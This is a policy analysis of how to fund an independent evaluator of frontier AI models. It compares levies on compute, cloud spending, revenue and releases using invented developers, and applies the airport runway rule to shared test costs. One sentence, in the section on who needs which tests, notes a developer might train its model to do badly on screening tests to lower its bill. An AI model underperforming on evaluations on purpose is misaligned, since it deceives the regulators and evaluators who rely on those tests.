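A limit on yearly changes should apply to the fund's total budget before it applies to any company's bill. When shares change quickly, a limit on individual bills helps the faster-growing company at its competitor's expense. Based on 2025 revenue, OpenAI would have paid $44 million of a $60 million levy and Anthropic $16 million. Based on revenue from the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic's share would be $38 million. If the law capped increases in any company's bill at 50% a year, Anthropic would pay $24 million, and OpenAI would pay $36 million instead of $22 million.

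A limit on the total budget doesn't have this problem. The law could cap annual budget growth at, say, 15% unless the legislature approves more, and let the board exceed the cap for a serious incident. That exception would resemble the NRC's safety waiver.

The fund should reset its charges on fixed dates. If a new budget is late, the fund should recalculate its charges from the old budget at the start of the year, then correct them when the new one passes. A second calculation halfway through the year could change the instalments if expected income or spending had moved by more than 10%. Smaller differences could wait until the next year, to avoid a series of trivial corrections.

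The fund must also decide what to do with a surplus. FINRA collected $1.4 billion from its members in 2025 and is returning $100 million, after rebating $50 million of its 2024 fees (Barnes, *FINRA returns US$100 million to members, 17 months after announcing fee hike*). Sometimes it postpones fee increases instead. It set its trading fee at zero for the last quarter of 2026 and delayed planned increases by two years (Gayed, 2026, *FINRA Just Made Trading Fees Vanish for Q4*).

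Who gets the money back depends on the method. The 2025 rebate goes to firms that paid fees that year and were still active members at the end of December, so a firm that paid for six months and then left gets nothing. A zero fee helps whoever trades in those three months. An AI fund would have so few payers that it could credit each developer in proportion to what it had paid, and could give any developer that had left its share in cash.

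### When one of a few payers merges, leaves or disputes its bill

A merger affects a levy most when developers split it equally. If five developers each pay $12 million and two of them merge, the four remaining companies must each pay $15 million to raise the same $60 million. The merged company saves $9 million and the other three each pay $3 million more, even though the evaluators have the same models to test. The fund could prevent this by charging the merged company two shares until the next budget, when it could check whether the merger had reduced the work. A levy based on revenue or compute avoids most of the problem because the merged company is charged on the combined revenue or compute of the original two.

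The departure of a large payer is harder to handle. In general, if a company with share s leaves and the budget stays the same, every other bill is multiplied by:

1 ÷ (1 − s)

When one of 92 reactors closes, each remaining reactor's share of a fixed cost rises by about 1%. If Anthropic and OpenAI were the only payers and Anthropic stopped developing frontier models, OpenAI's bill would rise from $22 million to $60 million. The increase would be smaller with more payers, but if a company with a 20% share left, the rest would still pay 25% more.

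If a developer left, some costs would fall because the evaluator would have fewer models to assess, but spending on leases and permanent staff would take longer to reduce. The law could require the developer to pay its share until the end of the budget year, plus part of any longer commitments the fund had made while the developer was a member. A government contribution could cover the remaining gap for another year. Without one, the fund might have to either raise the levy very steeply for the remaining payers or lose staff it had spent years recruiting.

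A dispute can stop the money even though the developer is still in business and its models still need testing. The reserve needed to survive a dispute is:

reserve = monthly budget × disputed share × months without payment

If an AI evaluation fund spent $5 million a month and a payer responsible for 63% of that withheld its fees during a year-long dispute, the fund would need about $38 million to cover the gap. The FDA keeps a reserve for drug reviews equal to 10 to 14 weeks of spending, which for an AI fund of this size would be only about $12 million to $16 million.

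It would be much cheaper to make developers pay first and dispute the charge afterwards, with interest on any refund. Meta and TikTok had to keep paying their EU supervisory fees even after they won in court. Under this rule, the AI fund would mainly need to cover late payments. Covering three months without its largest payer would take about $9.5 million, which the fund could build up over three years by adding a little over 5% to its annual charges.

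Courts may order fee collection to stop, particularly if the legislature left gaps in the law. After a federal appeals court held the funding model for the Consolidated Audit Trail unlawful, SIFMA urged the SEC to halt the fees immediately in its *Request for the Commission to End Consolidated Audit Trail (“CAT”) Fees* (2025).

The Universal Service Fund has a similar problem. In October 2026 another appeals court threw out the fund's contribution factor for the last quarter of 2025. *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (Clement, 2026) held that the FCC exceeded its authority by relying on USAC, the company that has run the fund for almost 30 years, to set the factor, because Congress had never specifically authorised the FCC to create the company. The ruling directly affects only that quarter, but *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC* (Lide and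 Stokes, 2026) warns that its reasoning threatens USAC's legal basis. Consumer groups plan to challenge the decision.

A developer could bring the same challenge against an independent fund for paying evaluators if Congress created the levy but left a federal agency to set up a nonprofit corporation to run it. The statute should therefore create the fund, or expressly authorise an agency to do so, and state who calculates the charge and who approves it.

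## How do the bases compare when applied to the same developers?

Of the six charges compared here, only a two-part fee keeps pace with the cost of testing when developers release more models. It still loses money if a developer passes off a new model as an update, and it would lose most of its income under a cap based on profit. The comparison applies all six to the same five imaginary developers and uses only invented numbers.

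### Five developers and one budget

Evaluation costs $200 million a year. Shared costs take $120 million, and each of the year's 20 releases adds $4 million.

| Developer | Training compute, in units of 10^26 FLOP | Rented cloud computing | Model revenue | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (owns its data centres) | 30 | $0 | $20 billion | 4 |
| B | 40 | $30 billion | $45 billion | 8 |
| C | 20 | $17 billion | $30 billion | 5 |
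| D (publishes its models' weights) | 8 | $2 billion | $1 billion | 2 |
| E (new entrant that uses distillation) | 2 | $1 billion | $4 billion | 1 |
| Total | 100 | $50 billion | $100 billion | 20 |

Each of the following charges raises exactly $200 million. In the two-part fee, 0.12% of revenue covers the shared costs and $4 million per release covers the rest. The bills are in millions of dollars.

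| Charge | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 million per unit of compute | 60 | 80 | 40 | 16 | 4 |
| 0.4% of cloud spending | 0 | 120 | 68 | 8 | 4 |
| 0.2% of revenue | 40 | 90 | 60 | 2 | 8 |
| $10 million per release | 40 | 80 | 50 | 20 | 10 |
| $40 million flat | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Two-part fee | 40 | 86 | 56 | 9.2 | 8.8 |

The developers would lobby for different bases. A would want a levy on cloud spending, because it would pay nothing. D would want one on revenue, because it gives its models away and earns little. E would pay least under a levy on compute or cloud spending, and B would pay least under a flat charge. The two-part fee is neither the cheapest nor the most expensive option for any of the five, which might make it easier to agree on.

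One check on fairness is whether each developer pays at least the extra cost of its own assessments, which is $4 million per release. The cloud levy fails this check because A pays nothing for $16 million of testing, and the revenue levy fails because D pays $2 million for $8 million of testing. Under the compute levy, E covers its one assessment but contributes nothing to the shared costs, even though distillation may have given it a model nearly as capable as B's.

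The other three charges pass, but the flat charge is a very heavy burden on D, taking 4% of its revenue compared with less than 0.1% of B's.

D's low revenue also means businesses can run its models without paying for any testing. Kalkar and colleagues suggest companies that adopt AI should contribute to the fund as the market for evaluation grows. That would spread the cost of testing D's models more fairly, but the fund would have to bill many more companies.

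### What happens when something changes

The next table shows how much each charge would raise, in millions of dollars. Every rate stays the same, and only one thing changes at a time.

| Change | Cost | Compute | Cloud | Revenue | Release fee | Flat | Two-part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Every developer doubles its releases | 280 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 400 | 200 | 280 |
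| B moves to its own data centres | 200 | 200 | 80 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Half of all compute leaves the count | 200 | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| B labels four releases as updates | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 160 | 200 | 184 |
| A profit-based cap exempts B and C | 200 | 80 | 12 | 50 | 70 | 120 | 58 |

If releases double, the release fee collects $120 million too much because $6 million of each $10 million payment was meant for shared costs, which don't grow. Levies based on compute, cloud spending or revenue all leave the fund $80 million short, as does the flat charge.

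The fund could raise those rates, but then other developers would help pay for one company's extra releases. If B alone doubled its releases from eight to 16, evaluation costs would rise by $32 million. B would pay all of it under the two-part fee, $14.4 million under a revenue levy with a higher rate, and $6.4 million under a higher flat charge.

This test assumes that compute and revenue stay the same while releases double, which is unlikely. If revenue doubled too, the two-part fee would collect $400 million against a cost of $280 million, so the fund would still have to reset the 0.12% rate every year.

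If B moves to its own data centres, cloud spending falls from $50 billion to $20 billion, so the rate has to rise from 0.4% to 1% to raise the same amount. C's bill then rises from $68 million to $170 million. A and B pay nothing, although they account for 70% of the compute and 12 of the 20 releases.

**Half of compute is not counted.** This could happen if the law didn't count the attempts a model makes during reinforcement learning. The rate would have to double to $4 million per unit to raise the same total. Bills would stay the same if every developer's count fell by half, but developers rarely train in the same way. If A's count fell from 30 to 25, B's from 40 to 10 and the others' by half, A's bill would rise from $60 million to $100 million and B's would fall from $80 million to $40 million.

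E trained its one model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP. If half of that went uncounted, the model would no longer be above New York's threshold, and E would owe nothing under any levy that used that threshold, whatever its base. With a flat charge, the other four developers would then have to pay $50 million each.

**B labels four releases as updates.** The evaluator still has to test the four models, so its costs don't change. Each relabelled model saves B $10 million under the release fee and $4 million under the two-part fee, so the release fee falls $40 million short and the two-part fee falls $16 million short.

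Raising the fee to fill the gap would leave B with much of its gain. The release fee would rise to $12.5 million, and B would pay $50 million instead of $80 million. Under the two-part fee, the charge per release would rise to $5 million, and B would pay $74 million instead of $86 million.

**A profit-based cap exempts B and C.** This cuts the revenue levy's yield by $150 million, or three-quarters. Every other charge would also lose much of its yield, since B and C are two of the biggest payers under most of them.

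The fund couldn't realistically recover the money from the other three. Doing so would require a revenue rate of 0.8%, which would bring A's bill to $160 million. If the levy were capped at 0.05% of net income, as in the EU's Digital Services Act, A could owe that much only if its net income were at least $320 billion.

If the cap applied only to the annual part of the two-part fee, B and C would still pay $52 million for their own assessments, so the fund would lose $90 million instead of $142 million.

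### Limits of the example

The sizes of these shortfalls are a poor guide to which problem is most likely. B is unlikely to build its own data centres to avoid a 0.4% levy, but it could easily rename four models. The example also leaves out the cost of collecting each charge.

The fund could misjudge how evaluation costs divide between shared costs and costs per release. If the true figures were $80 million in shared costs and $6 million per release, 20 releases would still cost $200 million, so the mistake might not show in the first year's accounts. If releases then doubled to 40, evaluation would cost $320 million but the fee would raise only $280 million.

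The example also assumes one assessment per release, which may not match the law. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act lets the evaluator decide how often to report on a very large developer, provided it reports at least every six months. A developer that released nothing could still need several reports a year. Under such a law, the second part of the fee should depend on the number of assessments.

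The July text has some features of a two-part fee, since large developers would pay a registration fee and, separately, pay their auditors. An auditor's pay could not depend on its findings. But the registration fee would not cover developing shared tests, and each developer would choose its own auditor.

Comparing the bases arithmetically also cannot show whether evaluators would do better work under a levy. Brundage and colleagues consider several alternatives to payment by the developer, including levies, pools run by regulators and payment by insurers. They find little evidence on how well these work and say the best payment model for frontier AI remains unclear.

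### Dividing the shared costs like a runway

The two-part fee splits the shared $120 million in proportion to revenue, so D pays $1.2 million of it and B pays $54 million. This is easy to calculate, but it ignores which tests each developer needs. Airports face a similar problem in deciding how much to charge each plane for a runway, because one long enough for the largest plane also serves smaller ones at no extra cost.

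Under a rule proposed for landing charges, all users split the cost of the runway length that the smallest planes need. Everyone except the users of the smallest planes then splits the cost of the extra length needed by the next size up, and so on, until only the users of the largest planes pay for the last stretch.

For an evaluation fund, the stretches of runway would be sets of tests:

| Tests | Cost | Developers that need them | Share for each |
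|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $50 million | All five | $10 million |
| More demanding | $30 million | A, B and C | $10 million |
| Most demanding | $40 million | A and B | $20 million |

A and B each pay $40 million, C pays $20 million, and D and E pay $10 million each.

The general formula puts the n users in order of need, where c₁ is the cost of serving the first alone, c₂ the cost of serving the second alone, and so on:

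bill for user i = c₁ ÷ n + (c₂ − c₁) ÷ (n − 1) + … + (cᵢ − cᵢ₋₁) ÷ (n − i + 1)

In this example, the costs are $50 million for D and E, $80 million for C, and $120 million for A and B. C is third in order of cost, so it pays 50 ÷ 5 + 0 ÷ 4 + 30 ÷ 3 = $20 million.

Littlechild and Owen showed in *A Simple Expression for the Shapley Value in a Special Case* (1973) that the runway rule gives the same answer as the Shapley value, a standard method in game theory for dividing a joint cost. If the developers joined the fund one at a time, each would pay for any tests it needs that earlier arrivals hadn't already paid for. A developer's bill is the average of this payment over all possible orders of joining.

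C arrives first in one-fifth of the orders and pays $80 million. In another two-fifteenths, it arrives after D or E but before A and B, and pays $30 million. In all the others, A or B has already paid for everything C needs. C's average is therefore 80 × 1/5 + 30 × 2/15 = $20 million, as before.

The rule has uses outside airports. Thomson (2014), in *Cost allocation and airport problems*, explains that ranchers have used it to share the cost of irrigation ditches, where those furthest from the water need the longest ditch. *Cost Allocation for Inertia and Frequency Response Ancillary Services* (2023) applies it to the cost of keeping an electricity system stable, so that a generator that requires more backup pays for the extra backup.

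### Is the runway rule fair?

Under the rule, no group of developers pays more than it would cost to build the tests that group needs. D and E together pay $20 million, while their tests alone would cost $50 million. This protection matters because a group that paid more would be subsidising the others. But it doesn't narrow the choice much here, because splitting the $120 million equally, at $24 million each, would also meet this condition.

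Thomson describes a stricter condition, under which each user pays at least an equal share of what its own needs would cost. With five developers, the minimum is $10 million each for D and E, $16 million for C, and $24 million each for A and B. The runway rule and an equal split meet this condition, but dividing by revenue doesn't, because D and E would each pay less than $10 million.

*The Shapley Value as Aircraft Landing Fees* proves that only this rule has a certain list of natural properties. That is a good argument for the rule if a legislature wants those properties, but other reasonable aims lead to different rules. One alternative tries to give every developer the same saving compared with paying for its own tests, without making any bill negative. Under that rule, A and B would pay $53.3 million each, C would pay $13.3 million, and D and E would pay nothing.

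A second version of the two-part fee adds $4 million per release to the runway shares. The bills are again in millions of dollars.

| How the fund divides the shared costs | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By revenue | 40 | 86 | 56 | 9.2 | 8.8 |
| By the runway rule | 56 | 72 | 40 | 18 | 14 |

The runway rule moves $30 million of the cost from B and C to the other three. It charges A as much as B for the shared tests, even though A's models earn less than half as much. D's total bill nearly doubles to 1.8% of its revenue. If the law limited bills to 1% of revenue, D would pay $10 million and somebody else would have to cover the remaining $8 million.

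Companies could also save by merging. If B and C became one company, their combined share of the $120 million would fall from $60 million to $47.5 million, and the other three would pay the difference.

Airports reduce this problem by counting landings instead of airlines. An AI fund could divide the cost of each set of tests equally among the releases that need it. B would then pay $60.8 million and A $30.4 million. However, B would again gain more by labelling new models as updates. Thomson also describes a version that gives each user a weight. If the weight were revenue, B would pay $64.4 million and D $500,000, and B and C would no longer save money by merging.

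### Who needs which tests?

The runway rule works only if the fund can determine which tests each developer needs. The FRONTIER Act's size tiers could be a starting point, because each tier adds duties to those of the tier below. A fund could split the cost of each tier's added duties among the developers subject to them.

The bill sorts developers by revenue and spending, but the tests a developer needs depend on what its models can do. Suppose the evaluator found that E's distilled model was as good at breaking into computer networks as A's and B's models, and that E therefore needed every set of tests. E's share would rise from $10 million to $30.8 million, the same as A's and B's, and C's share would fall to $17.5 million.

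E would have a strong reason to dispute that decision, or even to train its model to do badly on the short tests that determined its group.

Some tests also can't be ranked on a single scale from basic to demanding. D publishes its models' weights, so an evaluator would want to test how easily outsiders could remove the safeguards. A, B and C might need harder tests in most areas, but not in that one.

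According to Thomson, the runway rule can handle needs that branch in this way, because it still divides the cost of each part equally among those who use it. If $10 million of the basic tests applied only to published weights, D would pay that amount alone and all five would split the other $40 million. D's share would rise to $18 million, and every other developer's would fall by $2 million.

Developers that change their plans because of the levy are harder to deal with, because the basic runway model treats each user's needs as fixed. If C could avoid the more demanding tests by holding back one capability from its models, it would save $10 million a year, and A and B would each pay $5 million more. That would be good if C's models became safer, but bad if C kept the capability for internal use.

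Taxpayers could also cover some of the shared costs. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that governments should fund the development of frontier tests as a public good, as they fund other scientific measurement, and that public institutes should pay enough to recruit leading experts as evaluators. If taxpayers paid the whole $120 million, the developers would owe only $4 million per release, or $32 million for B and $4 million for E.

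There is a good case for some public money, because regulators, researchers and customers all use the results. But full public funding would make taxpayers cover 60% of a cost that the developers' own products create. As a compromise, the government could pay for the $50 million of basic tests. Under the runway rule, A and B would then each owe $30 million of the shared costs and C $10 million, while D and E would pay only when they released a model.
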